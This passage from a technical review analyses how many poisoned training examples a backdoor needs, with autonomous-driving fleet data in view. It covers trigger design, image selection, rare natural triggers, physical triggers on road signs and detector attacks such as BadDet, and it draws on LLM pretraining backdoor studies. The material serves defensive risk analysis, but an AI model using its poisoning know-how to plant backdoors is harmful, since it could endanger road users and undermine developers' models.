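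The patch attack has a sharp threshold. With random selection, its attack success rate (ASR) rose from almost zero at 54 images to 62.6% at 108. The blended trigger's ASR rose more smoothly, so its minimum count depends heavily on the ASR required. The clean-label attack had a much lower ASR than the other two at every count above 54.

The patch attack needed many more poisoned images when the classification task changed. Zhu and colleagues repeated it on CIFAR-100, which has 50,000 pictures, as CIFAR-10 does, but sorts them into 100 classes. Poisoning 99 randomly chosen images gave an ASR of 8.1%, compared with 62.6% for 108 images in CIFAR-10. Even 495 images gave only 64.8%. Dilution does not explain the difference, because the two datasets are the same size.

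Results for the same attack also differ between papers. In *The Eminence in Shadow* (Feng, Pu and colleagues, 2025), the patch attack must poison 7% of the dataset to exceed 90% ASR. That would be 3,500 images in a dataset the size of CIFAR-10, whereas Zhu and colleagues came close to 90% with 432.

At the other extreme, Yang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Diversity Matters*, used 20 poisoned images in CIFAR-10, or 0.04%. They tested patch and blended triggers on three datasets, using 20 to 150 poisoned images per test, and averaged 96.3% ASR. The best rival selection method in each test averaged about 91.7%, so their selection method explains only a small part of the success. Differences in triggers and training set-up probably explain much of the gap with earlier papers.

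These disagreements concern c, the part of the poison requirement that does not depend on dataset size. For one family of trigger, c can apparently vary more than a hundredfold. A developer who uses a single published count as a safety margin could be wrong by that much, even before accounting for the size of the fleet dataset.

### Why some poisoned images matter more than others

Poisoned images contribute very unequally to a backdoor, but a poison count gives them all equal weight. Li, Xia and colleagues (2023), in *Explore the Effect of Data Selection on Poison Efficiency in Backdoor Attacks*, tracked how often a network learned a poisoned image and later got it wrong, which they call a forgetting event. In CIFAR-10 with a 5% poisoning ratio, about 62% of the poisoned images had no forgetting events after the network learned them.

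The easily learned images were mostly redundant. When Li and colleagues removed poisoned images, starting with those the network had forgotten least, ASR barely changed until more than half were gone. Removing the most-forgotten images first weakened the backdoor most. When they added more poison instead, the number of never-forgotten images rose in proportion, while the number forgotten more than once hardly grew, so past a certain point most extra poison is redundant.

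An attacker can therefore use fewer images by choosing which ones to poison. Li and colleagues estimated that their selection method needed 50% to 65% fewer images than random selection to reach the same ASR when the attacker knew the victim's network and training settings, and about 20% to 60% fewer when the attacker did not. With the number of images fixed at 500, an earlier version of the method raised average ASR from 87.1% to 92.3%.

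Choosing which images to poison helps most around the threshold. With 27 patched images, the selection algorithm used by Zhu and colleagues made no difference, because 27 were too few for any choice of images to help. It added about 14 percentage points at 108 images and about two at 432. *A Proxy Attack-Free Strategy for Practically Improving the Poisoning Efficiency* (2023) also found that the gain shrank at higher counts, with the average for the patch attack on CIFAR-10 falling from 3.0 points when 1.5% of the images were poisoned to 2.3 points at 2%.

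The boundaries between classes are part of the explanation. Feng and colleagues found that a mislabelled image close to a boundary shifts the network's weights about ten times as much as a similar image deep inside a class. Few clean images lie near the boundary to hold it in place. They report an ASR of at least 90% using a trigger designed around this effect, with no more than 0.01% of the data poisoned, which would be five images in 50,000. The trigger consists of faint, precomputed pixel changes, which would probably be hard to reproduce on a physical object in front of a car.

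The variety of the poisoned images also matters. When Li and colleagues chose 500 images purely by a score meant to identify useful ones, the backdoor worked less well than with 500 random images, probably because the high-scoring images were too alike. Choosing at random from the 5,000 best-scoring images worked better than either. Yang and colleagues start from the same problem, that a network can learn the same thing from different images that each look useful.

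For driving data, this suggests that results for random selection are usually the better guide. An attacker who alters an existing dataset can choose which images to poison, but one who places an object where fleet cars will film it has only some control over the scene and doesn't control which frames the developer keeps. Many of those frames will also look alike, so they may be less effective than the same number of varied images in CIFAR-10.

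### How far the older results carry over to current models

Recent image studies rarely address dataset size. Yang et al. and Feng et al. vary the trigger, the chosen images or the network, mostly to reduce the amount of poisoned data needed on standard benchmarks. The recent image-text studies described earlier also mostly leave out dataset size, since they vary the amount of poisoned data but not the amount of clean data.

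There is some evidence that newer image networks don't always need less poison. *Backdoor Directions in Vision Transformers* (2026) examined backdoored vision transformers, which split an image into small squares and process them much as a language model processes words. With 1% of the images poisoned, some of these models reached an ASR of only about 40% to 70%, and lower shares generally failed. In the datasets used, 1% is 500 to 1,000 images, more than the largest number Zhu and colleagues used on CIFAR-10.

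The vision transformers are much larger than the network that Zhu and colleagues attacked, so the advantage of size that Carlini and Terzis found within one family of models doesn't simply carry over to another. But the experiments also used different triggers and training methods, and the transformer study used ready-made models from the BackdoorBench collection, so it's unclear whether the type of network caused the difference.

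Nobody appears to have repeated the size test by Carlini and Terzis on a current image model while varying the poison count and the amount of clean data separately. A repeat would need several poison counts at each dataset size, including very low ones in the small datasets, because the two rules differ most there. It would also need to go well beyond 3 million images, which is only 0.3% of a fleet dataset with a billion frames.

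## Why the number can matter more than the share, and when the share returns

Adding clean data did almost nothing to stop the backdoor in the pretraining runs by Souly and colleagues or in the image experiment with 300 poisoned pictures. This is probably because most clean examples don't contain the trigger, so training on them does little to weaken the backdoor. Clean examples that do contain the trigger could weaken it more, and a fleet dataset may hold many of them.

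### How a model learns a rare trigger

In the example of the stop sign with the yellow square, suppose the model computes a score for "speed-limit sign" by adding up pieces of evidence, one of which is w × t. Here t is 1 if the square is in view and 0 if it isn't, and w is a weight that starts near zero. The backdoor works once w is large enough to outweigh the evidence from the red octagon.

After each batch of frames, training changes every weight in the direction that reduces the model's errors on that batch. For w, the change is

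change in w = (η / B) × sum of (e × t) over the batch

where η is the learning rate, B is the number of frames in the batch, and e is the error on each frame, meaning the gap between the label and the prediction. A clean frame without the square has t = 0, so it adds nothing to the sum, however large its error. A poisoned frame adds e. One pass over the dataset therefore changes w by about

η × m × e / B

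The total change in w does not depend on the dataset size N, because nothing pushes w back between poisoned frames. With 250 poisoned frames and batches of 1,000, a poisoned frame appears about every four batches in a dataset of a million frames and about every 4,000 batches in a dataset of a billion, but the total change is the same.

This calculation is a simplification, not a published result. A real network has no ready-made input for yellow squares, so it has to learn to detect them with weights it also uses for other things. It can still come close to the simple case: in the original stop-sign experiment, some neurons responded only when the trigger was in view. In many networks, a neuron with zero output passes no correction back to the weights that feed it, so training on clean frames would change such a neuron very little.

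### What the experiments support

Several measurements fit this account. Four fully poisoned batches were enough to backdoor Pythia, regardless of how much clean text it had already trained on. Souly and colleagues needed more poisoned examples when they fine-tuned Llama at lower learning rates. When they lowered the rate steadily during training, poison placed at the end was much less effective, because each exposure then moved the weights very little.

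The simple formula matches the result only roughly. It predicts that a sixteenfold rise in the learning rate would cut the poison needed by a factor of 16, but on GPT-3.5-turbo the rise cut it by a factor of 4.5.

The central step, that clean examples barely counteract the backdoor, is an inference from results like these. Souly and colleagues did not measure how individual clean examples changed the weights, and their explanation of the batch-density results is also still a hypothesis.

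Clean data without the trigger can sometimes make a backdoor harder to plant, so the number of poisoned examples isn't always all that matters. In Souly and colleagues' experiments, twenty poisoned examples could plant the Llama backdoor at the start of fine-tuning but not at the end, after 10,000 mostly harmless examples. With only 1,000 examples beforehand, the attack at the end needed fewer poisoned examples. They suspect that the clean training shifted the weights to a state from which the backdoor was harder to learn.

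Training on clean data also weakens a backdoor that the model has already learned. In Pythia, the attack success rate (ASR) fell roughly with the logarithm of the amount of clean training, so each further drop of the same size took several times as much text. Clean examples probably alter weights that the trigger detector shares with ordinary processing. Many developers also use weight decay, which shrinks every weight slightly at each step. In the simplified calculation, if training runs long enough for this shrinkage to balance the pushes from the poison, w settles at a level proportional to m/N, so the share matters again. Such weakening might explain why the backdoor with 75 poisoned images was less effective in larger datasets, although nobody has tested that.

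Clean examples counteract a backdoor much more strongly when it acts without its trigger. This is consistent with the finding by Pallakonda and colleagues that clean data kept the backdoor dependent on its trigger.

### A theory of how strong the trigger must be

In *Why Backdooring Neural Networks Is So Easy?*, Seddik and Seddik (2026) solved a simple model exactly to find how strong a trigger must be at a given poison share. Clean inputs belong to two equally common classes, each with a bell-shaped (Gaussian) spread around its own centre. The attacker takes a fraction π of one class, moves those points a distance α in a fixed direction, and gives them the other class's label. The direction is the trigger and α is its strength, which for an image roughly means how visible it is. Because only one class contains poison, the poison share of the whole dataset is π/2.

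The classifier is

f(x) = w·x + (β/2)(u·x)² + c

and the sign of f decides the class. The first term is an ordinary linear classifier, with a list of weights w. The second measures how far an input lies along a direction u and squares the result. Seddik and Seddik call the whole function a quadratic neuron. They compare two cases. Without feature learning, β is zero and only the linear part is left. With feature learning, u lines up with the trigger, as if the network had developed a feature for spotting it.

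In the linear case, the poison tilts the classifier by an amount proportional to π × α, where π is the poisoned share of the data and α is the distance the trigger moves an input. The trigger also moves a test input by α in the same direction, so the tilt shifts that input's score towards the attacker's class by an amount proportional to π × α². If the share falls, the attacker must increase α in proportion to π^(−1/2) to keep this shift constant.

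With feature learning, β is proportional to π × α². For a triggered input, (u·x)² is also proportional to α², so the total effect is proportional to π × α⁴. As π falls, the trigger strength needed therefore grows only as π^(−1/4).

Suppose an attacker has 250 poisoned frames and the dataset grows from 100,000 frames to a billion. The poisoned share falls by a factor of 10,000. The trigger must then become 100 times stronger without feature learning (the square root of 10,000) or 10 times stronger with it (the fourth root).

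When the share is small, the poison doesn't noticeably lower clean accuracy in either case, because one class gains about as much accuracy as the other loses. ASR levels off at the same point below 100% with or without feature learning, at about 98% for a classifier with 93% clean accuracy.

To check the two laws, Seddik and Seddik fitted Gaussian clouds to pairs of classes from three image datasets and drew 10,000 artificial samples for each test. They then searched for the weakest trigger that reached an ASR of 60% or 90%. The required strength closely followed the predicted powers. For clouds fitted to ships and birds from CIFAR-10, with 1% of one class poisoned and a trigger strength of 3, the ASR was 97% with feature learning and 28% for the linear classifier without it. The linear classifier also got about a third of clean inputs wrong, so its 28% is not evidence of a backdoor. A weaker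 trigger also sufficed for neural networks when training let their features change.

### Does the theory explain a constant count?

Seddik and Seddik present their result as the theoretical counterpart of the near-constant count in language models. It helps explain why an attacker with a tiny share may not need an enormous trigger. But it doesn't predict a constant count, because the effect still depends on the share in both laws. If the attacker uses the same trigger at every dataset size, α is fixed, so keeping π × α⁴ constant means keeping the share π constant, which is the fixed-share rule. In the notation m* = c × N^g, feature learning can make c much smaller, but g stays at 1.

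The language-model experiments conflict with that prediction. Souly and colleagues used the same trigger phrase throughout. For their 600-million-parameter model, 100 poisoned documents failed to implant the backdoor with half the usual amount of training text, and 250 succeeded with double the usual amount. The larger dataset was four times the size of the smaller one, so it would have required more than 400 poisoned documents if the number needed had risen in proportion to the data.

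Larger models might represent the same phrase more distinctly, which would in effect strengthen the trigger. The largest dataset is 43 times the size of the smallest, so the fourth-root law requires a trigger about 2.6 times stronger for it. A larger model could conceivably strengthen the trigger that much, but this effect can't explain the runs in which the model stayed the same size.

The theory could not have produced a count because it assumes unlimited data. It describes the best possible classifier for the whole distribution of inputs, so it includes neither N nor training steps. The gradient calculation, by contrast, adds up the updates a model receives during training. In the theory's setting, clean data works against the backdoor. Clean inputs also vary a little along the trigger direction, so any weight on that direction adds some error to all of them.

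The tests also used much larger poison shares than those that matter for a fleet dataset. The smallest value of π in the search for the weakest trigger was 1%, or 0.5% of all the data. The poison share in the largest language-model run was about 3,000 times smaller than that 0.5%, and a share of 250 frames in a billion would be 20,000 times smaller.

It is also unclear whether a network would find the trigger direction from so little poison. In the main analysis, Seddik and Seddik set u to the best direction themselves. When they learned u through training instead, the alignment reached between 64% and 95% of the maximum, but they had poisoned 10% of one class. But a weak alignment may be enough. By their formula, if one in a million examples of the class is poisoned, the quadratic effect dominates once the alignment passes about 3% of the maximum.

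### Stronger triggers can backfire

Both laws assume that the trigger is equally strong in training and in use, and they imply that a stronger trigger always helps the attacker. *When Stronger Triggers Backfire* (Flynn, Goldhirsh and colleagues, 2026) kept the test trigger fixed and varied only the strength of the trigger in the training data. As the training trigger got stronger, the attack success rate rose and then fell.

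They proved this for linear classifiers trained on Gaussian data. For the simplest error measure, the weight that the classifier puts on the trigger is close to

A × α / (B + C × α²)

where A, B and C do not depend on α. When α is small, the poisoned examples hardly stand out and the weight is small. When α is very large, a small weight is enough to fit them, so training has no reason to increase it. That weight is then too small for a weaker trigger to change the prediction.

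Flynn and colleagues saw the same rise and fall when they trained ResNet-18, a standard image network, on two CIFAR-10 classes with 5% of the images poisoned. The trigger was a 2-by-2-pixel patch in the corner. Clean accuracy rose as the training trigger became stronger, because the network could fit the poisoned images without disturbing what else it had learned.

On the road, the trigger's strength will probably differ from its strength in training, because distance and light change how strongly an object stands out. But the formula suggests that this mismatch gives little protection against rare poison. The peak lies at α = √(B/C), and C is roughly proportional to the poison share. If the share is 10,000 times smaller, the trigger has to be about 100 times stronger before extra strength starts to reduce the backdoor's effect.

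Flynn and colleagues also found that triggers work best along the directions in which clean data varies least. Seddik and Seddik's formula implies the same, although they describe it the other way round. The best trigger for an attacker is therefore one that doesn't resemble anything in the ordinary data.

### When the share returns

In the yellow-square example, the clean frames had no effect on w because none of them contained the square. Now suppose that a fraction r of the clean frames does contain the trigger, or something the model can't tell apart from it, with the correct label. These are contradicting frames, and there are about rN of them. Among all the frames that show the trigger, the attacker's label holds for a fraction

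q = m / (m + rN)

Dividing the top and bottom by N gives

q = (m/N) / (m/N + r)

The outcome therefore depends on how the poison share compares with the trigger's natural frequency. Each poisoned frame raises w, and each contradicting frame lowers it. If the model can't separate the two kinds of frame, the usual training methods teach it to give the attacker's label a probability of about q. A model that picks the likeliest label would choose the attacker's once q passes 50%.

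The formula is a rough estimate made for this reference, not a result from the literature. The table applies it to 250 poisoned frames.

| Training frames (N) | Trigger in 1 of 10,000 clean frames | Trigger in 1 of 1 million | Trigger in 1 of 1 billion |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100,000 | 96% | Over 99.9% | Over 99.9% |
| 10 million | 20% | 96% | Over 99.9% |
| 1 billion | 0.2% | 20% | 99.6% |

In a dataset of a billion frames, a trigger that occurs naturally in one frame in a million appears in about 1,000 clean frames. With 250 poisoned frames added, the attacker's label holds for 250 of the 1,250 frames containing the trigger, or 20%. If the trigger occurs naturally in one frame in a billion, only about one clean frame contradicts the attacker's label, which then holds for over 99% of the frames containing the trigger.

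Solving for m shows how much poison the attacker needs:

m = rN × q / (1 − q)

For any fixed r above zero, this count grows in proportion to N, which is the fixed-share rule. But the attacker also needs enough poisoned frames for the model to learn the trigger. If that minimum is 250, the attacker needs 250 poisoned frames as long as there are few contradicting ones. For a trigger that occurs in one frame in a million, contradicting frames start to outnumber the 250 poisoned ones when the dataset reaches 250 million frames. The number of poisoned frames needed stays roughly constant below that size and rises with the dataset above it, so both rules can be right for the same trigger.

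A small experiment can mislead for the same reason. If the trigger occurs in one frame in 10,000, a dataset of 100,000 frames contains only ten that contradict the 250 poisoned frames, so the attack should work. A dataset of a billion frames would contain 100,000 contradicting frames.

The estimate ignores model capacity. A large network might use some small difference to tell poisoned frames from contradicting ones, or it might memorise individual frames. There is some evidence that models draw such fine distinctions. When Souly and colleagues tested Pythia on phrases that resembled the trigger, those phrases sometimes activated the backdoor at first. Further clean training quickly removed these false activations, while the response to the real trigger faded slowly. Objects that resemble a trigger may therefore protect the model less than the formula suggests.

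It also leaves out repeated sampling. Developers may show a model some kinds of scene more often than others, which changes the number of exposures to poisoned and contradicting frames. If training used each poisoned frame four times as often as each contradicting frame, 250 poisoned frames would count as 1,000. In the one-in-a-million case, q would rise from 20% to 50%.

### A common roadside object and a rare pattern

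An attacker might want the model to misread any stop sign with a rubbish bin beside it. Frames that show a bin but no stop sign don't contradict the poison, so r has to be the frequency of stop signs with bins beside them, which is much lower than the frequency of bins.

Suppose that one frame in 10,000 shows this combination. A fleet dataset of a billion frames then contains about 100,000 correctly labelled examples. The attacker would need 100,000 poisoned frames to match that number and 900,000 to reach a q of 90%. Those 900,000 frames are 0.09% of the dataset, so the attacker again needs a fixed share, roughly one frame in a thousand. A trigger this common would also be hard to hide, because a working backdoor would make the model misread ordinary stop signs in routine tests.

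At the other extreme, a printed design that appears nowhere else might have a natural frequency of one in a billion or lower, so a fleet dataset would contain one contradicting frame or none. Collecting ten times as much clean data would add perhaps ten such frames, far too few to outweigh 250 poisoned ones. Adding a few hundred correctly labelled frames of the design would work much better, but the developer usually doesn't know what the trigger is.

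These frequencies are assumptions for illustration. A developer could estimate r for a suspected object by searching its own data, but not for a trigger that nobody has thought of.

### Experiments with everyday objects as triggers

Everyday objects can act as triggers. *Backdoor Attacks Against Deep Learning Systems in the Physical World* (2020) tested seven, including sunglasses and bandanas, on face recognition. That took more than 3,000 photographs, so Wenger, Bhattacharjee and colleagues (2022), in *Natural Backdoor Datasets*, looked for a method that took less work. They searched two public image collections for objects that often appear together, such as jeans and skateboards. They then gave images containing both objects a false label and used them as the poison.

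With three everyday triggers from one of the collections, the backdoored models gave the attacker's label to 68% of triggered images on average. Clean accuracy was 72%, compared with 79% without a backdoor. The results are modest for a poison share of 20%, which is hundreds of images even in a small dataset.

Wenger and colleagues chose clean images without the trigger object, so r was zero. They also rejected triggers such as hands and eyes, which are so common that they could activate the backdoor by accident. The experiment therefore shows that a network can learn an ordinary object as a trigger when the clean images don't contain that object. A fleet dataset, however, might contain thousands of correctly labelled frames that show the same two objects together.

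More direct evidence comes from federated learning, in which many participants each train a copy of a shared model on their own data and a server combines the changes. *How To Backdoor Federated Learning* (2018) describes an attempt to make a shared model classify certain cars as birds. The triggers were features already present in the pictures: green paint in 30 images, racing stripes in 21, and a vertically striped wall behind the car in 12. In the main tests, only the attacker had images with these features. If honest participants have similar images, the attack still succeeds, but the backdoor fades from the shared model sooner. That fits the idea that contradicting examples weaken a backdoor, but it doesn't show how many are needed to defeat an attack.

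Backdoors tied to rare inputs seem to last longer. *Backdoor Attacks and Defenses in Federated Learning* (2023), a survey, notes that honest participants can dilute a backdoor that relabels ordinary images, such as dogs labelled as cats, but have much less effect on one that uses inputs rare in their own data. *Attack of the Tails* (2020) tested backdoors on such inputs and found that they persisted for a long time. Strict defences stopped some of them, but also shut out honest participants whose data was unusual. A carmaker that discarded rare scenes to remove poison would have a similar problem, because a driving model needs to learn from them.

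Natural-looking triggers work well in this setting. *Beyond Corner Patches* (2026) used changes such as added sunglasses and reached high attack success under five methods of combining the participants' updates, with little loss of clean accuracy. But that attacker also controlled how one copy of the model was trained, and adjusted the training to keep the backdoor effective after the server combined the updates. An attacker who can only place frames in a fleet dataset lacks that control, so contradicting frames would probably weaken their backdoor more.

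## Object detectors: poisoned images, poisoned boxes and attack goals

Poisoned examples are harder to count for object detectors than in the earlier experiments on language models and classifiers, because one image can contain many boxes. Researchers have planted backdoors in detectors by poisoning between 0.14% and 70% of the training images. Much of that range comes from differences in the attacker's goal and level of control, and in what the researchers counted.

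### Many predictions for one object

A detector produces far more candidate boxes than there are objects in the image. During training, the software matches some candidates to each labelled object and trains the detector to classify the rest as background. In use, the detector discards low-confidence candidates, and most designs then remove near-duplicates.

This makes some attack goals harder than others. To create a false object, the model only has to detect the trigger as an object. To change a class, at least one candidate on the object has to be assigned the attacker's class with enough confidence. To make an object vanish, every candidate on it must fall below the confidence threshold for every class, because a single remaining candidate is enough for the object to be detected. Suppose ten candidates cover a pedestrian and the trigger suppresses each of them 95% of the time. If they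 failed independently, all ten would disappear only about 60% of the time. Real candidates tend to fail together, so the true figure would be higher.

Dunnett, Arablouei and colleagues (2026) explain in *Backdoor Mitigation in Object Detection via Adversarial Fine-Tuning* that some detector designs match several candidates to each object during training, while others usually match only one. DINO, a transformer-based detector, usually matches only one.

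They also describe a kind of dilution within a single image. The training loss adds up errors over all the candidates, so the correction for one object competes with corrections for the background and everything else in view. They raise this as an obstacle to repairing a backdoored detector, but it presumably hinders the attacker too. One poisoned sign at a crowded junction may therefore affect training less than the same sign on an empty road.

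### Counting images or counting boxes

In *CIS-BA*, Zhao, Lang and colleagues (2025) used an arrangement of two objects, a person under an umbrella, as the trigger. They searched for it in COCO, a public collection of everyday photographs used in most detector studies, and changed the labels of the people under the umbrellas. They poisoned 1,779 of the 118,287 training images, or 1.5%.

Those 1,779 images contain 3,645 person-umbrella pairs, about two per image. COCO has roughly seven labelled objects per image, or about 850,000 in total, so if one label in each pair is altered, about 0.4% of the labels are poisoned. The poison share of the same data is therefore 1.5% when counted by image and 0.4% when counted by label.

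A study should report both the number of poisoned images and the number of poisoned boxes, because neither count is right for every purpose. The number of images is probably safer for comparing studies. Boxes in the same image always reach the model in the same training step, and they share light, camera and background. A model therefore probably learns less from twenty poisoned boxes in one frame than from twenty boxes in twenty different frames. Similarly, Souly and colleagues needed more poisoned samples in total when they packed more of them into each batch.

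Papers use the term "poisoning rate" for the share of images poisoned, the share of boxes poisoned, and other quantities. Dunnett and colleagues compared several attacks in their BadDet+ experiments and found that some rates referred to images and others to objects. For one attack, the rate was the probability of pasting a triggered object into an empty part of the scene.

Even repeat tests of the same attack can differ in this way. In the original BadDet study's changed-class attack, Chan and colleagues put a trigger on every object in a poisoned image that was not in the target class. When Dunnett and colleagues repeated the attack, they poisoned only one object per image. At the same nominal rate on a dataset like COCO, the repeat had several times fewer poisoned boxes.

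### BadDet's results by attack goal

Chan and colleagues attacked Faster R-CNN and YOLOv3, two detectors that were standard at the time. They trained them on COCO, which has 80 object classes, and on the smaller Pascal VOC, which has 20. The table converts the share of images they poisoned into approximate counts, assuming the standard training sets of 5,011 images for VOC2007, 16,551 for the combined 2007 and 2012 sets used in the vanishing attack, and 118,287 for COCO.

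| Attack goal and poison share | Poisoned images, VOC | Poisoned images, COCO | Faster R-CNN ASR, VOC / COCO | YOLOv3 ASR, VOC / COCO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| False object, 10% | 500 | 12,000 | 98.1% / 95.4% | 98.3% / 95.8% |
| Changed class, object beside the trigger, 30% | 1,500 | 35,000 | 88.2% / 62.8% | 75.7% / 59.4% |
| Changed class, every object in the image, 30% | 1,500 | 35,000 | 61.5% / 47.4% | 75.7% / 48.5% |
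| Vanished object, 20% | 3,300 | 24,000 | 67.3% / 80.0% | 55.3% / 57.4% |

False objects were the easiest goal by a wide margin, with the lowest share of poisoned data and the highest attack success rate (ASR). Chan and colleagues argue that this is because the model only has to memorise the trigger, whereas a trigger that makes an object vanish has to cancel that object's features. They also checked that the vanishing patches were not simply covering the objects, and found that the patches hid fewer than 5% of objects from detectors without a backdoor.

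The ASR for changed classes is lower on COCO partly because of how it is scored. Chan and colleagues divide the number of changed objects by all labelled objects outside the target class, so an object the detector never finds counts as a failed attack. COCO contains many small objects that the detectors struggle to find with or without a trigger, which lowers the maximum possible ASR regardless of the amount of poison.

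Some attack goals also depend on how common the target class is. When Chan and colleagues switched the target from people to sheep, the vanishing attack on Faster R-CNN dropped from 67.3% to 37.2%. They conclude that this attack needs more objects of the target class, but the drop may simply reflect the smaller number of poisoned images. They poisoned only 1% of the images (about 170) for sheep, compared with 20% (about 3,300) for people, presumably because so few images contain sheep. The attack that creates false objects worked just as well with sheep as with people, since the attacker can place a trigger in any image.

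### Why the false-object results fit both rules

The false-object attack had nearly the same ASR with about 500 poisoned images on VOC2007 as with about 12,000 on COCO, a 10% share in both cases. This could support the fixed-share rule, but it could equally mean that 500 poisoned images would have been enough on COCO too.

Both runs should work if a false-object backdoor needs 100 poisoned images at any dataset size, because both use more than that. They should also work if it needs 2% of the dataset, since both exceed that threshold too (about 100 images on VOC2007 and 2,400 on COCO). When an attack's success rate is already close to 100%, we can't tell how much less poison would have been enough, so the exponent g could be 0, 1 or anything in between.

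The vanishing results are further below 100%. With the share held at 20%, COCO had about seven times as many poisoned images as the VOC set, and ASR was 13 percentage points higher on COCO for Faster R-CNN and two points higher for YOLOv3. If only the share mattered, ASR should have stayed level. But in attacks that change an object's class, ASR fell even though the number of poisoned images rose more than twentyfold. The two datasets differ in their classes, object sizes and how crowded the scenes are, and any of these differences could outweigh the effect of the poison count.

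### Did the objects really vanish?

*Untargeted Backdoor Attack Against Object Detection* (Luo, Li and colleagues, 2022) aimed to make detectors miss any object carrying the trigger, whatever its class. The poisoning rate was 5% on COCO. That would be about 5,900 images if the rate refers to images, or more than 40,000 boxes if it refers to objects. Dunnett and colleagues read it as referring to objects.

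Luo and colleagues put the trigger on objects in the test images and measured how far mean average precision (mAP) fell, but did not report an ASR. On these images, the backdoored Faster R-CNN had an mAP of 10.6, compared with 35.2 for a clean detector. On ordinary images, the backdoor reduced mAP only from 37.4 to 36.9. The researchers also printed the patch, stuck it on objects such as a pair of scissors and a mobile phone, and filmed them with an iPhone. The detector misses the marked objects in their example frames, but they give no success rate for the physical test.

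An attack can lower mAP without making objects vanish, because extra boxes around an object count as errors even when the detector still finds it. When Dunnett and colleagues repeated the attack and counted each disappearance, Faster R-CNN's mAP on triggered images was 3.75, but only 44% of the objects had disappeared. They found duplicate boxes on some objects and phantom boxes beside others.

The table gives their results for vanishing attacks on COCO. Each cell shows the ASR, followed by the mAP on clean images in brackets.

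| Attack | FCOS | Faster R-CNN | DINO |
|---|---|---|---|
| No backdoor | (39.2) | (37.0) | (50.4) |
| Luo and colleagues' attack | 28.7% (37.6) | 44.4% (20.4) | 97.9% (41.6) |
| Variant of that attack | 35.1% (37.3) | 39.7% (36.6) | 97.4% (38.0) |
| Attack that leaves the labels unchanged | 55.2% (35.5) | 61.9% (35.1) | 79.9% (38.5) |
| BadDet+, with altered training | 97.0% (38.0) | 98.5% (36.1) | 97.6% (44.4) |

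The first three attacks rely on poisoned data alone. Under these attacks, FCOS and Faster R-CNN still detected between 38% and 71% of the triggered objects. Dunnett and colleagues conclude that vanishing attacks need control of the training process, not just poisoned data.

Their own results for DINO don't fit so strong a conclusion. Poisoned data alone made almost every triggered object disappear, but clean mAP fell by 9 to 12 points. The drop was much smaller when they repeated the tests on traffic signs. With the trigger in fixed positions, the variant in the third row hid 94.4% of the signs from DINO and reduced mAP from 59.3 to 56.3, while BadDet+ hid 97.8% and reduced mAP to 53.2. The same data-only attack hid only 4.2% of signs from Faster R-CNN.

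DINO's training assigns only one candidate to each object, which may explain part of the difference because an attacker has fewer candidates to suppress. It can't explain all of it, because the attack that left the labels unchanged hid only 32% of objects from DINO until Dunnett and colleagues varied the trigger's size during training. A developer can't take a failed attack on one detector as evidence that another is safe.

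### When the true class survives

In a changed-class attack, the detector may report both the attacker's class and the true one. Dunnett and colleagues measured both rates for the original BadDet attack on traffic signs. With the trigger in fixed positions, Faster R-CNN reported the attacker's class for 95.7% of signs but still reported the true class for 85.7%. YOLOv5 reported the attacker's class for 96.6% and the true class for 3.1%, so with that detector, poisoned data alone was enough to replace the true class on most signs.

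They also tested the detectors on images with physical triggers on real signs. Faster R-CNN reported the attacker's class for 94.1% of these signs but also reported the true class for 99.0%. YOLOv5 reported the attacker's class for 82.1% and the true class for 21.8%. The vanishing attacks that relied on data alone mostly transferred poorly. The variant that hid 59% of signs from FCOS in digital tests hid only 15% of the signs with physical triggers, though it still hid 70% from DINO.

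### Raising the share costs clean accuracy

Poisoning more images does not always fix a weak detector backdoor. When Dunnett and colleagues poisoned every available image in the traffic-sign data, FCOS and Faster R-CNN still output the true class alongside the attacker's for some signs. The original BadDet attack worked as intended only on DINO and YOLOv5, and only with more than half of the images poisoned. For the vanishing attack of Luo and colleagues and its variant, more poison raised ASR but severely reduced clean mAP.

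The dataset was small. In another test, Dunnett and colleagues describe 50 images as about 2% of the clean training data, which implies around 2,500 images in total. Poisoning half of them therefore means poisoning about 1,250 images. That count does not sound out of reach for an attacker on a fleet dataset, although a 50% share would.

The loss of clean accuracy is also less reassuring for large datasets. Poisoning half of a 2,500-image set removes half of the clean examples, so the detector gets worse. Adding 1,250 poisoned frames to a billion clean ones would barely affect accuracy on ordinary scenes, so a large dataset removes one of the constraints that stopped these attacks from using more poison. The experiment didn't test whether 1,250 frames would still plant the backdoor among a billion.

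BadDet+ avoids the problem by adding a penalty to the training loss whenever the model confidently reports the true class of an object carrying the trigger. On COCO, this gave an ASR above 97% for changed classes on all three detectors, which still reported the true class for at most 3.2% of objects. But the attacker has to control the training code, and half of the images were also poisoned. The results are relevant to a carmaker that hands training to an outside company or starts from a model someone else trained. They are of little use for judging an attacker who can only get frames into the dataset.

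### A threshold near 0.9%

For the umbrella trigger, Zhao and colleagues varied the number of poisoned images and measured the effect on YOLOv3. The attack success rate (ASR) rose with the share of poisoned images and levelled off once that share reached about 0.9%, or roughly 1,065 images. They treat 0.9% as the minimum and advise choosing a different trigger if too few images contain the arrangement.

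The threshold comes from one dataset, one trigger and one test video, so it could just as well be a fixed count of about 1,065 poisoned frames as a fixed share of the dataset. With a billion frames, the share would be nine million poisoned frames and the count about a thousand.

Frames that contradicted the poisoned ones may also have influenced the threshold. Zhao and colleagues do not say whether the umbrella images they left unpoisoned stayed in the training set with correct labels. If they did, there would have been about 700 of them at the 0.9% mark, and only 60% of the umbrella images would have had the attacker's label.

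To test the attack in real scenes, Zhao and colleagues filmed nine videos with changing light, distance and viewing angle. In the six where the umbrella stayed in position, the attack made YOLOv3 and the newer YOLOv8 label the person as a stop sign or miss the person entirely, with average success rates of 98.8% to 99.7%. In the other three, where the arrangement kept changing, the averages were 95.4% to 98.0%.

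The nine videos contain 17,100 frames, which is less than five minutes of footage at 60 frames per second. They show few people and umbrellas, and each frame is almost the same as the one before it. The results show that the backdoor can work outside COCO, but they estimate its success rate much less reliably than 17,100 separate scenes would.

The backdoor also sometimes fired when the person and umbrella were not in the required arrangement. The false-trigger rate in such frames averaged between 0.5% and 3.9%, but it reached 11% in one video, where the misfires came when the pair was very close to the required arrangement. A trigger made from a common arrangement could therefore show up in routine testing.

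Zhao and colleagues altered only the labels, not the images, so their attack suits someone with access to the annotation process rather than someone who puts objects in front of fleet cars. Both detectors started from pretrained weights and trained for only 10 or 15 epochs, so the reported numbers may not apply to a detector trained from scratch.

### Twenty images in one study, tens of thousands in another

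The lowest count comes from *TransCAB* (Ma, Li and colleagues, 2022), which used a T-shirt as the trigger and poisoned 20 of 14,041 images (0.14%). It reports an ASR above 90% in a range of real scenes, both for making the wearer disappear and for changing the wearer's class. Success varied greatly with the choice of the 20 images.

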